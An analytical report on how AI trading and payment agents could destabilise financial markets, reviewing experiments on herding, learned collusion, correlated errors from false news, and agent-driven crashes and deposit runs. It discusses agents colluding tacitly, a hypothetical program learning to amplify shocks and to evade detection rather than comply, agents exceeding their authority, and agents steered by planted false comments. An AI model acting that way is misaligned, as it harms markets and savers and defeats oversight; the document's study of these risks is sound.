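In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a laboratory task that earlier researchers had given to people. Traders act in turn, and each gets a private clue about an asset's value and can see what happened before. In this experiment, herding means ignoring the clue and copying the others.

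Whether a trader should copy earlier traders depends on the price. Say an asset is equally likely to be worth £0 or £100, and each trader gets their own clue, which is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy, which suggests that their clues pointed to £100. The third trader's clue points to £0. The three clues together put the chance of £100 at 70%, so the third trader values the asset at £70 and should buy if the price is fixed at £50. But in a market, the first two purchases raise the price. A fair price after two clues pointing to £100 is about £84, so the third trader should sell.

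The language models relied on their own clues more than the people had and copied others less. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. However, when they explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd where herding was the best choice.

The reassurance also depends on the clues being independent. Agents at different firms may read the same news and analysts, so they could all sell at the same moment without copying one another. An agent can therefore pass this test and still contribute to a crash.

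### Traders that learn to collude

Programs can also learn to cooperate at other traders' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) describes a simulated market in which the well-informed traders were learning programs. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate with each other. In some conditions they still earned almost as much as a full cartel would, according to *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech that discusses the study.

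To see how this can be profitable, suppose two traders both know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110. Each share either of them buys raises the price by 1p, and for simplicity both pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | £106.67 | £1,111 |
| Both hold back | 250 | £105.00 | £1,250 |
| Only one holds back | 250 and 375 | £106.25 | £938 and £1,406 |

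A trader who stops holding back gains £156 once. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, the first loses £139 in every later round. A program that gives enough weight to future rewards therefore does better by holding back, as long as its rival can detect when it stops.

In quiet markets, the programs in the study used the price to detect breaches, and a large enough move triggered the punishment. In noisy markets, the price revealed too little for that, but the programs became too cautious, which had much the same effect on profits. Anand and colleagues compare this second route to the hot stove effect, because in both cases the programs learn something they should not, according to the theory of the game.

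Hall reports that collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the example, the price stops at £105 instead of £106.67, further from the true value of £110. The loss of liquidity matters more for systemic risk, because a forced sale moves the price further in a less liquid market. An outside shock might also look like a breach and set off aggressive trading by every program at once, but the study's findings concern profits and market quality, not crashes.

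The result also appears in other markets. Anand and colleagues cite Calvano and colleagues (2020), whose Q-learners colluded when setting product prices, and Fish and colleagues (2024), whose language models did the same. These are repeated games with the same few competitors. Real markets have new entrants and changing conditions, which make tacit collusion harder to learn and sustain.

### Better models and the news they share

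In a September 2026 preprint, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues tested whether more capable language models trade more alike. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios and compared the part of each decision that the gap between price and fair value did not explain. This part was more similar between pairs of models with higher scores on general tests. Coming from the same company had no detectable effect on similarity.

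The shared part made up about half of a single model's variance (0.010 of 0.021), which implies a correlation of about 0.48. By the effective-number formula, even a very large number of such traders would count as only about two independent ones.

The link with capability is less certain than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The scenarios also varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and two capable models may have agreed because both responded sensibly to those details. Ross and colleagues accept that the unexplained part can include well-reasoned decisions.

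They then put three models, one at a time, into a simulated market with a single asset. Its fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 at the two-thirds mark. The other traders bought and sold at random. Each language-model trader saw recent prices, its own holdings and a noisy estimate of fair value.

Prices stayed closer to fair value when more of the traders were language models. When all of them were, the average gap between price and fair value was 1.3 to 2.1 points. More capable models did not always correct prices better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three tested, left the largest gap because it placed smaller orders when the price was wrong.

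The benefit reversed when every agent received the same false information. In each round, every agent received eight comments, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. For example, just after the value jumps to 120, the price may still be near 100. An agent that believes the comments puts the value at roughly 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy. In a market of only language models, the average gap rose to between five and seven times the gap in a market of only random traders.

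The agents erred together under narrow conditions, in which the comments all pointed the same way, disputed the estimate directly and reached every agent. When the comments mixed ordinary good and bad news, every order still pushed the price towards fair value, although prices swung more as the share of language models rose. The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow instructions in what they read. The agents had little else to check the comments against. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times, with a market maker who never withdrew.

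Firms could try to reduce the danger by using models from different families, but this has a limit. Suppose that half of the variation in each trader's errors is unique to that trader, 30% is common to its model family and 20% comes from information that all traders share. The errors of two traders then have a correlation of 0.5 if they use the same family and 0.2 if they use different ones. Using many families would raise the maximum effective number of independent traders from two to five. Greater variety would help with British firms' reliance on a small number of suppliers, but it would not help if every model received the same false story.

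### Four hundred agents and one headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, another September preprint, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three recent language models handled a single holding. All three sold everything after one false headline. They did the same when given a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

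Wang and Saxena then used the decisions they had measured to set how agents behaved in a simulated market. With 400 agents, the false headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, so buyers had little time to respond.

A second test, without false news, started with a 9.2% crash, about the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the crash to 17.3%. The agents therefore amplified the fall by a factor of 1.88, which corresponds to a g of about 0.47 in the simple feedback formula.

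| Control | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| The pause that American exchanges apply to large shares | Never began in 300 runs with the false headline |
| Automatic freeze on orders, without waiting for the language model | Removed both effects |
| Hard loss limits outside the language model | Removed both effects |

The exchange pause starts only after a share has spent 15 seconds at the edge of its price band. A fall that ended sooner would not trigger it, which may explain the result. The other two controls act on the agent, and they have a clear advantage over asking the model to be careful because they still work when the model's judgement is faulty.

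Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none with a halt that bypassed the language model. None of the seven with released code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are academic designs, so they don't show what a bank's systems lack, but people who build their own trading agents may copy them.

The effect of a loss limit depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. A limit that blocks further orders removes a seller, while one that requires the agent to sell its holding adds one. This explains why loss limits succeeded in the simulation, although rules that protected individual funds made the 1987 crash worse. The simulation therefore does not support stop-losses in general.

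The figure of 400 is not a threshold for real markets either. Wang and Saxena note that the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. If each agent held £2,000 of the same share and sold it within a minute, buyers would face £300 million of orders. The same sales might go unnoticed if they were spread across thousands of different shares and several days. The effect depends on the value the agents sell at once compared with what buyers will take, and neither amount can be worked out from the number of agents.

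### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Programs | What they had in common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learners | Experience of rare losses | Left a sound fund together |
| Anand and colleagues | Language models | Prompts, but not expectations | Split when the outcome depended on others |
| Hansen and Lee | Language models | Past trades, but separate clues | Copied less than people |
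| Dou, Goldstein and Ji | Learning traders | A price that could reveal breaches | Colluded |
| Ross and colleagues | Language models | Accurate estimates, then false comments | Corrected prices, then distorted them |
| Wang and Saxena | Language models | One false headline | Crashed the market |

Different types of program make errors for different reasons. The Q-learners misjudged a sound fund because of their own past losses, even without misleading news. The language models were not affected by past losses but could be misled by what they read. A test designed for one weakness could easily miss the other.

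Shared information can make traders right or wrong together, and it did both to the agents in the *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* market. Private information doesn't always make traders act differently. In the fund experiment, noisy private estimates made the language models act more alike.

If shared information is usually right, AI traders could improve a market's average performance while making its worst days worse. For example, prices might normally be 10 points from fair value. With AI traders, the gap might be 2 points on 99 days out of 100 and 60 points on the other day. The average gap would fall to about 2.6 points, so most measures of market quality would improve greatly, but a leveraged fund could fail on the one bad day.

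The experiments also keep the mix of traders fixed, but in a real market the mix changes as some traders succeed and others fail. Hall expects money to move towards the programs that perform best and away from the people they beat. New AI models might make the market more diverse at first, then less diverse once firms agree on which design works. Firms following the same strategy might then borrow more to sustain their profits, as Long-Term Capital Management's imitators did before 1998. Hall presents this as his intuition and accepts that varied data, training and time horizons could keep AI traders diverse.

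Reports of profitable AI trading are also a poor guide to how fast this will happen. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested by having them make trades, mostly outside live markets. Only 47 of the studies stated their trading costs, and a strategy that trades often can look very profitable if those costs are left out.

Central banks are building their own test, the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models under the same conditions. According to a project poster, the researchers want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. In June 2026 the BIS listed the project as ongoing, with a proof of concept and a report planned. The project may help to explain why the studies above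 disagree, but it is also a simulation, and it focuses on how managers divide up a portfolio rather than on trading within a second.

### Agents that move bank deposits

AI agents could speed up bank runs even if they never trade shares. The customers who withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, had to hear the news, decide what to do and make the transfer. An agent with standing permission to move money could do all of this without its owner's involvement.

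The speed of withdrawals matters because a bank needs time to turn its assets into cash. Suppose a bank holds £15 billion in cash and can borrow another £5 billion an hour against its loans. If customers withdraw £40 billion evenly over ten hours, the bank can pay all of them. If their AI agents withdraw the same amount within an hour, it can raise only £20 billion and has to stop paying, even though the quality of its loans hasn't changed.

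A bank could lose deposits quickly even if its customers aren't afraid it will fail. A customer might tell an agent to keep spare cash in whichever insured account pays the most interest. Banks rely on many customers not bothering to move for an extra quarter of a percentage point. If a million agents move money whenever they find a better rate, a bank could lose a large part of its funding because a competitor raised its rate overnight. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has considered what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. Agents that compare published interest rates would be responding to nearly identical information.

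Agents could also prevent some runs. An agent that knows the deposit insurance limit has no reason to withdraw a fully insured customer's money, whereas a frightened person may not check the limit. This would have helped less at Silicon Valley Bank, where most of the money was above the American limit of $250,000. Anand and colleagues argue that their findings also apply to bank runs. If so, language-model agents with their own information might withdraw mainly from weak banks, while agents that learn by trial and error might abandon sound banks after a single scare. But their experiment did not include a bank, a central bank or deposit insurance.

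Banks could slow agents down by limiting hourly transfers. As with trading halts, customers who knew about the limit might tell their agents to withdraw money earlier. Banks could instead arrange in advance to borrow more from the central bank at short notice. If the bank in the example could raise £25 billion immediately, it could pay out the whole £40 billion in the first hour.

This risk lies mostly in the future. In June 2026 Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, while people still made the transactions. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that step.

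### How firm is the line before autonomous goals?

The programs in these experiments pursued the goals that researchers gave them. Hall considers a harder case, an imaginary trading program called "Flo" that makes money by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, which would give it an incentive to make shocks bigger even though nobody had told it to.

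Flo could learn that from forced selling. Suppose it sells £10 million of shares, which lowers the price by 1%, and then buys them back. In a market without forced sellers, its average selling and buying prices are both 0.5% below the starting price, so it earns nothing. If the market also has leveraged funds with a feedback ratio of 0.5, their forced sales take the total fall to 2%. If the funds don't buy back at once, Flo buys back at an average of 1.5% below the starting price and makes about £100,000. A program that learns from rewards would repeat whatever led to that profit, even if it had no concept of a crash.

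Hall warns that such an incentive could appear only when a shock hits, in which case testing a program in calm conditions would reveal little. He suggests stress-testing programs for signs that they amplify shocks, and including the rules against market abuse in their training. However, a program trained this way might learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to comply.

Flo is a borderline case of an AI with autonomous goals. Its owner gave it the aim of making a profit, but not the method of amplifying shocks, which a responsible owner would not endorse. One test is whether Flo would keep amplifying shocks at a loss. If so, it would have acquired a goal of its own, rather than just a means to the profit it was told to earn. An owner might struggle to tell, because the evidence would come from rare and chaotic days.

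A program can also move towards the boundary after its owner has approved it. Breeden warned that agents' objectives might drift from their original goals or from public policy, and linked this to misalignment in some AI models. Hall describes two ways a program's behaviour could change without its owner changing an instruction. Retraining on new data can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier, so a program that once avoided selling into thin markets might start doing so after a long calm period. Programs that learn alongside one another can also change each other's behaviour, and even what they value.

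Hall called his 2024 argument a thought experiment and said he saw nothing like it in the market. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski). These were warnings about what might happen, but AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their authority. Those incidents make it harder to assume that an agent with a trading account would always stay within its instructions.

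The boundary is clear for a ten-line rule and much less clear for a program that finds its own strategies. But some protections work on either side of it. Lower leverage among other investors would weaken a crash caused by programs that follow their instructions, and would also reduce what Flo could earn by starting a crash.

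## Could such a failure become a catastrophe, and is it an AI safety problem?

The argument that obedient financial programs could cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. People delegate consequential financial decisions to automated systems.
2. These systems can fail together before anyone corrects them.
3. Such a failure can spread to credit and payments.
4. The harm that follows can be catastrophic, meaning mass death or lasting damage to civilisation.

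The premises have to describe one chain of events. The argument would fail if some credit crises could be catastrophic but the ones that programs can cause were always mild. The chances of each step also multiply. As an invented example, suppose that programs fail together in a serious way once every five years, that one in 20 of those failures spreads to credit or payments, and that one in 1,000 of those that spread becomes a catastrophe. There would then be one catastrophe every 100,000 years on average. If one in ten of those that spread became a catastrophe, there would be one every 1,000 years. We have a rough idea of the first two numbers from history but almost no idea of the last, so the fourth premise needs the most scrutiny.

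### From delegation to a credit crisis

The main objection to the first premise is that firms still keep advanced AI away from important decisions. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), there was little evidence that firms used it to approve loans, underwrite insurance or make core trading decisions. Firms had concluded that the gains didn't justify the risk because such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. But the premise doesn't require advanced AI, since conventional programs already do some of this work. The committee thought that firms might change their minds as the technology improved, and that adoption could then accelerate significantly.

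Correction often works, which counts against the second premise. The pound regained most of its loss within minutes in 2016, and investors had days to act in 2007. But people can see a joint failure coming and still not stop it. Over the weekend before the crash of October 1987, portfolio insurers' models already implied billions of dollars of sales, and the insurers made many of them on Monday.

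The third premise faces a harder objection. Leverage and short-term funding caused most of the damage in past credit crises, which might have been nearly as bad without any algorithms. That is a good reason not to blame algorithms for 2008, but a program could still contribute to a catastrophe by starting or deepening a fall when the financial system is already fragile. The Bank of England describes one way a fall could spread. In March 2026 hedge funds had record balances with prime brokers, the parts of large banks that lend to hedge funds. After a sharp fall in share prices, funds that also held gilts (British government bonds) might sell them, or banks might lend less to funds. The most leveraged funds in the gilt market had also borrowed heavily against American and European government bonds, so the selling could spread to those markets.

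Trouble in bond markets quickly affects households. In the first weeks of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, average rates on British two-year fixed mortgages rose by about 0.8 percentage points, and the number of mortgage products fell from around 8,500 to 7,000. Investors expected higher inflation and interest rates, so forced selling probably explains only a small part of these changes.

There is less evidence that such a failure could stop a country's payments. None of the market crashes discussed so far did. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, but customers could use their money on the Monday, after the American authorities promised to protect every deposit.

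### What the 2008 crisis cost

The 2008 crisis was the worst failure of credit since the 1930s, and its causes went well beyond algorithms. American output fell by about 4% between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009. Unemployment doubled to 10%, and more than 8 million jobs disappeared. In *How Bad Was It?*, Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that the country lost $6 trillion to $14 trillion of output, or 40% to 90% of a year's output. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without the crisis.

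Some of the economic damage from the Great Recession lasted for years. Ball (2014), in *Long-Term Damage from the Great Recession in OECD Countries*, estimated that the productive capacity of 23 rich countries in 2015 was on average 8.4% below its pre-recession path. That loss equals between four and five years of growth at 2% a year.

The effect on health is harder to measure. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler (2014), in *Economic Suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America*, estimated at least 10,000 more suicides from 2008 to 2010 than earlier trends implied. Friedman and Schady (2013), in *How Many Infants Likely Died in Africa as a Result of the 2008–2009 Global Financial Crisis?*, estimated 28,000 to 50,000 infant deaths, based on the usual link between national income and infant deaths rather than a count. But Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024), in *Lives vs. Livelihoods*,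 found that American death rates fell more in places where unemployment rose more, partly because the air became cleaner.

These harms were terrible, but they fall short of a catastrophe as defined here. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the covid pandemic, 300 times the top of the African estimate. Even a much deeper slump doesn't necessarily cause that many deaths. American output fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression, yet *Life and Death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) found that life expectancy rose during the worst years. Rich countries with working governments seem able to lose a great deal of output without mass death, but poorer countries have less protection.

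### Closing markets and lending without limit

The best objection to the fourth premise is that a financial loss is mostly a change in the records of who owns and owes what. The farms, power stations and hospitals are still there after a crash, and a government can change the records. But people rely on those records to buy food and fuel and to pay the workers who deliver them. If the records became useless for long enough, production could stop, though several official powers would have to fail first.

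Authorities can close a market for much longer than a flash crash lasts. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, as war spread in Europe and foreign investors sold American securities and took gold in exchange. Some brokers traded in the street until the exchange reopened, for bonds in late November and for shares on 12 December, with restrictions on prices. The US Treasury let banks issue emergency currency to pay depositors. Silber (2007), in *When Washington Shut Down Wall Street*, credits the Treasury's measures with preventing a financial collapse. The country evidently managed without its main share market for more than four months, though it had far fewer shareholders and leveraged funds than it has now.

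Exchanges can also cancel trades, but this works best within hours, before people have acted on them. Suppose a fund sells £10 million of shares at a mistaken price and uses the money to repay a bank, which lends it to someone else. If the exchange cancels the sale a week later, the fund owes £10 million that it no longer has.

A central bank can create its own currency, so it can lend without a fixed limit to firms that are short of cash. It can do less when a firm is insolvent, because another loan doesn't cover a loss, or when debts are in a foreign currency. Both problems arose in Iceland in October 2008, when its three largest banks failed within a week. Their assets were about ten times the country's annual output, and much of their debt was in foreign currency, so the state could not save them. Instead, it moved domestic deposits to new banks, kept domestic payments working and restricted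 flows of money abroad for more than eight years. Output fell by about a tenth and later recovered. The collapse did not become a catastrophe even though the state could not rescue the banks, but Iceland had only 300,000 people and could sell to a healthy world economy once the crisis passed.

A large country might have no such outside help, and its rescue also needs political support. The US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue plan on 29 September 2008 and did not pass a revised one until four days later. Inflation and government debt can also make a rescue harder. The Financial Policy Committee warned in March 2026 that the conflict in the Middle East could leave governments less able to respond to the next shock. In November, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reported that the Bank expected inflation of nearly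 5% in 2027 and had just raised interest rates for the first time in over three years. The Bank bought UK government bonds in 2022 while inflation was about 10%, but those purchases were small and temporary, and much larger ones could make inflation worse.

### Without payments or records

For such a failure to become a catastrophe, payments would have to stop for longer than people could find other ways to pay. In 1970 an industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months. Murphy (1978), in *Money in an Economy Without Banks*, describes how people kept paying with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew, and the economy kept running.

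Ireland also had plenty of cash, and the banks' records survived. A supermarket today takes cards from thousands of strangers and would find it much harder to give them credit. A payment failure lasting several weeks in a large city could therefore do far more harm than the Irish strike, unless the government quickly supplied cash, vouchers or food. But a crash in share prices wouldn't by itself stop card payments, which run on different systems.

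Lost records would be worse, because people would not know what they owed even after the systems worked again. Suppose a faulty program corrupts a bank's accounts for ten days before anyone notices. The bank can restore the last good copy, but it must then reconstruct every payment made since, which is 50 million payments at 5 million a day. Many of them also appear in other banks' records, so one bank can probably recover, but those records might be wrong too if the other banks ran the same faulty software.

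Officials are considering how to restore services after several firms fail at once. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) mentioned "bare metal" rebuilds, in which a firm reconstructs a system from scratch in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service. Breeden pointed to Ukraine's Power Banking programme as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions. These options were still under discussion in the summer of 2026, so British customers could not count on them.

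### When politics fails too

Germany in the 1930s is the most disturbing precedent. Danatbank, one of its largest banks, failed in July 1931. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) found that incomes fell further, and support for the Nazi party rose more, in cities whose firms had depended on the bank. The effect was stronger in places with a history of antisemitism. Danatbank's head was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed Jewish bankers.

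A banking crisis can therefore contribute to a catastrophe, but this one did so over years, through the decisions of voters and politicians, in a country that already had mass unemployment and a weak democracy. The United States had thousands of bank failures in the same period and kept its constitution. Political breakdown is the most credible way for a financial failure to end in mass death, but a trading program would also deserve the smallest share of the blame in that case, because so many people would have to act badly after the crash.

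The fourth premise is therefore possible but weakly supported. To become a catastrophe, a market crash would have to coincide with a long failure of payments or records, continue despite the authorities' rescue attempts, or cause a political disaster.

### Who shares the concern?

George Dvorsky made an early version of the argument in 2013, in Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* He worried about "weak" AI, which is expert only in a narrow area, being in control of powerful systems. It would have no common sense and could do great damage before anyone understood what was happening. He listed a global economic collapse among the possible disasters, but he expected a disaster of this kind to be containable, if only just. He conceded that flash crashes might not cause an economic disaster, and used them mainly to illustrate how fast automated systems had become. He doesn't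 explain how a trading error would lead to a collapse, and the third and fourth premises depend on that explanation.

Wellman and Rajan (2017), in *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, treat trading as a test case for regulating autonomous agents in general. They expect more capable agents to initiate more kinds of decision, which would call for clearer legal limits and better enforcement. Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, reports that Wellman thinks such agents are hard to control because they react extremely fast, can be copied cheaply, act independently, and adapt. Davey wrote the article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Wellman's team recreated spoofing in a simulated market to learn how to detect it, and he hopes that experience with today's agents will help people deal with far more capable ones. His evidence is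 relevant to the first two premises but hardly at all to the fourth.

Other researchers focus on harm that no single developer or program causes. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale AI risks partly by who is responsible, and their first category covers cases in which nobody is uniquely accountable. They cite the 2010 crash as an example and say that people were able to reverse the damage but might not always be able to. This overstates people's role in the recovery. Exchanges cancelled some trades, but prices recovered because buyers returned. In one *TASRA* scenario, automated companies increasingly trade with one another until people can no longer steer the economy or stop it from using up resources they need to live.

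*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops a similar idea. People have influence partly because companies and governments need their work, spending and taxes. As AI replaces people, institutions have less reason to serve them. Suppose investment programs find that the best returns come from automated companies that sell mainly to other automated companies. Owners get richer, prices never crash, and circuit breakers never trigger. This could do lasting damage to civilisation without the joint failure that the four-premise argument requires. The scenario is also much more speculative, because owners and voters would have years to change the rules, and nobody knows whether they would.

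Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers the most direct way to strengthen the fourth premise. She contrasts a sudden "decisive" disaster, usually caused by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Economic instability is one of those disruptions, so a financial failure could contribute to such a collapse even if it were not catastrophic by itself.

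Damage accumulates when shocks arrive faster than society recovers from them. Suppose a society's ability to cope with shocks starts at 100 points, each shock reduces it by 10, and the society regains 2 points a year. It recovers fully if shocks come ten years apart, but if they come every two years, it loses a net 6 points per shock and is down to 70 after ten years. In March, the Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern about large, frequent and overlapping shocks, though over a much shorter period and with much smaller stakes. Kasirzadeh's argument would be stronger with evidence that AI-related shocks arrive faster than societies recover.

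### Does irrecoverable harm need an opponent?

Many people who worry about AI catastrophes would not include financial programs among their concerns. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on capable systems that plan, understand their situation and seek power in ways their operators didn't intend. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. A program that sells too many shares doesn't resist either. It doesn't hide a copy of itself, bribe an employee or destroy the backups when staff disconnect it, so people can make mistakes and try again.

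In *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano (2019) describes a scenario closer to the financial worry, in which the world depends on so many automated systems that it can't recover when they fail together. But in his scenario, some of those systems have learned to seek influence and no longer work for their owners.

Irrecoverable harm can happen without an opponent. A false warning could start a nuclear war, and a species can die out by accident. But the objection that such harm needs an opponent is strong for finance, because authorities can suspend debts, replace money and restore accounts. It is weakest where a financial failure leads to war or the end of a democracy, since no central bank can reverse either.

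Others think this is a job for ordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue for treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies and for making society resilient instead of preparing for a superintelligence. British regulators have mostly taken that approach, with rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. When the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms in 2022 how their rules should apply to AI, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using it safely (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Firms have an interest in saying so, but the approach has had successes. After the gilt crisis of 2022, regulators required pension schemes' LDI strategies to keep larger reserves of liquid assets, and the sector remained resilient when gilt yields jumped in March 2026.

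But that improvement followed a crisis. Financial regulators have often learned from failures, which works only if society survives each one well enough to learn from it. The FCA is trying to learn from smaller events. The Legal 500 reports that firms will have to tell the FCA about serious AI failures and near misses, as well as other major incidents. Aviation has a similar reporting practice.

Whether such a failure is an AI safety problem depends partly on what the term covers. Research that makes one model follow its operator's intentions would not prevent a thousand programs from selling at once, even if each did what its operator intended. Research on how many agents behave together could help, and it belongs to AI safety as much as to economics. But the measures with the best record, such as limits on leverage and larger reserves, come from financial regulation, and they work whether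 the seller is a person, a simple rule or an AI agent.

### What British officials have concluded

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a wait-and-see approach to AI that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe that the financial sector was prepared for a major AI incident. The MPs asked for AI-specific stress tests. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would let financial regulators oversee the services those companies supply to the sector.

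Breeden replied on 1 April that the Bank did not accept this description. She listed its principles for managing models, its surveys, its meetings with firms and its simulations of AI traders. She agreed that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate test for AI-driven market shocks. Most of the work she listed was monitoring, research or guidance. Little of it put new limits on what firms could do with AI, and no supplier had yet been designated. The Bank was clearly doing more than waiting, but the MPs could reasonably ask what would make it act.

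On the same day, the Bank published the Financial Policy Committee's view that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee was especially concerned that a firm might gain from using agents for payments or trading while others bore some of the harm, such as more fraud or sharper market moves. It asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on both uses. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, asked the committee to consider the risks from frontier models and agents, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026). In November the committee still saw only limited use of agents in the activities most important to the financial system. According to Business Quarter, the committee had also found no settled answer to who should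 be liable, or pay compensation, when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

Another official warning about AI concerns a sharp fall in AI share prices, which could happen even if people made every trading decision themselves. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that such a fall could reduce British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, about a third of the fall in British output in 2008 and 2009.

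None of these officials predicts a catastrophe in the sense used here. Their job is to protect financial stability, so the fact that they don't mention mass death is only weak evidence against it, but they also don't describe how a financial failure could cause it.

### Why cyber attack ranks higher

In June 2026 Breeden called the growing ability of AI agents to carry out cyber attacks her "most proximate" concern for financial stability, ahead of agents that trade or make payments. Cyber risk also featured prominently in the Bank's July and November financial stability reports.

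An attacker can pick a day when markets are already under stress, hit several banks at once, corrupt the backups before touching the accounts, and interfere when staff try to repair the damage. A faulty trading program would do these things only by bad luck. A cyber attack can therefore meet Carlsmith's condition of an opponent who resists correction, even if the AI involved obeys its user perfectly. It also threatens payments and records directly, rather than through a fall in prices.

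The danger still has limits. Bailey wrote in July that the most advanced models had planned and carried out attacks in test environments, but that this didn't show they could reliably break into well-defended targets. The models were also expensive to run at scale, and their makers restricted access to the most powerful versions. He didn't expect these limits to last. Breeden noted that models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced ones.

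Fixing security flaws can also cause outages, because any change to software can break something. Anthropic said that by 22 May its Claude Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and firms need to fix the real ones quickly. Suppose a bank installs 500 software fixes a year and one in 1,000 causes a serious outage. On average, it would have one such outage every two years. If the number of fixes rose to 5,000 a year, it would have five outages a year. If staff also had less time for testing and the failure rate doubled, it would have ten.

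When many banks install the same faulty fix from a supplier, their systems can fail at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Bailey warned that the large number of fixes could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use. This danger is closer than a cyber attack to the problem of algorithms that correctly follow instructions, because each firm would be following good security advice and its software would install exactly what the firm had approved.
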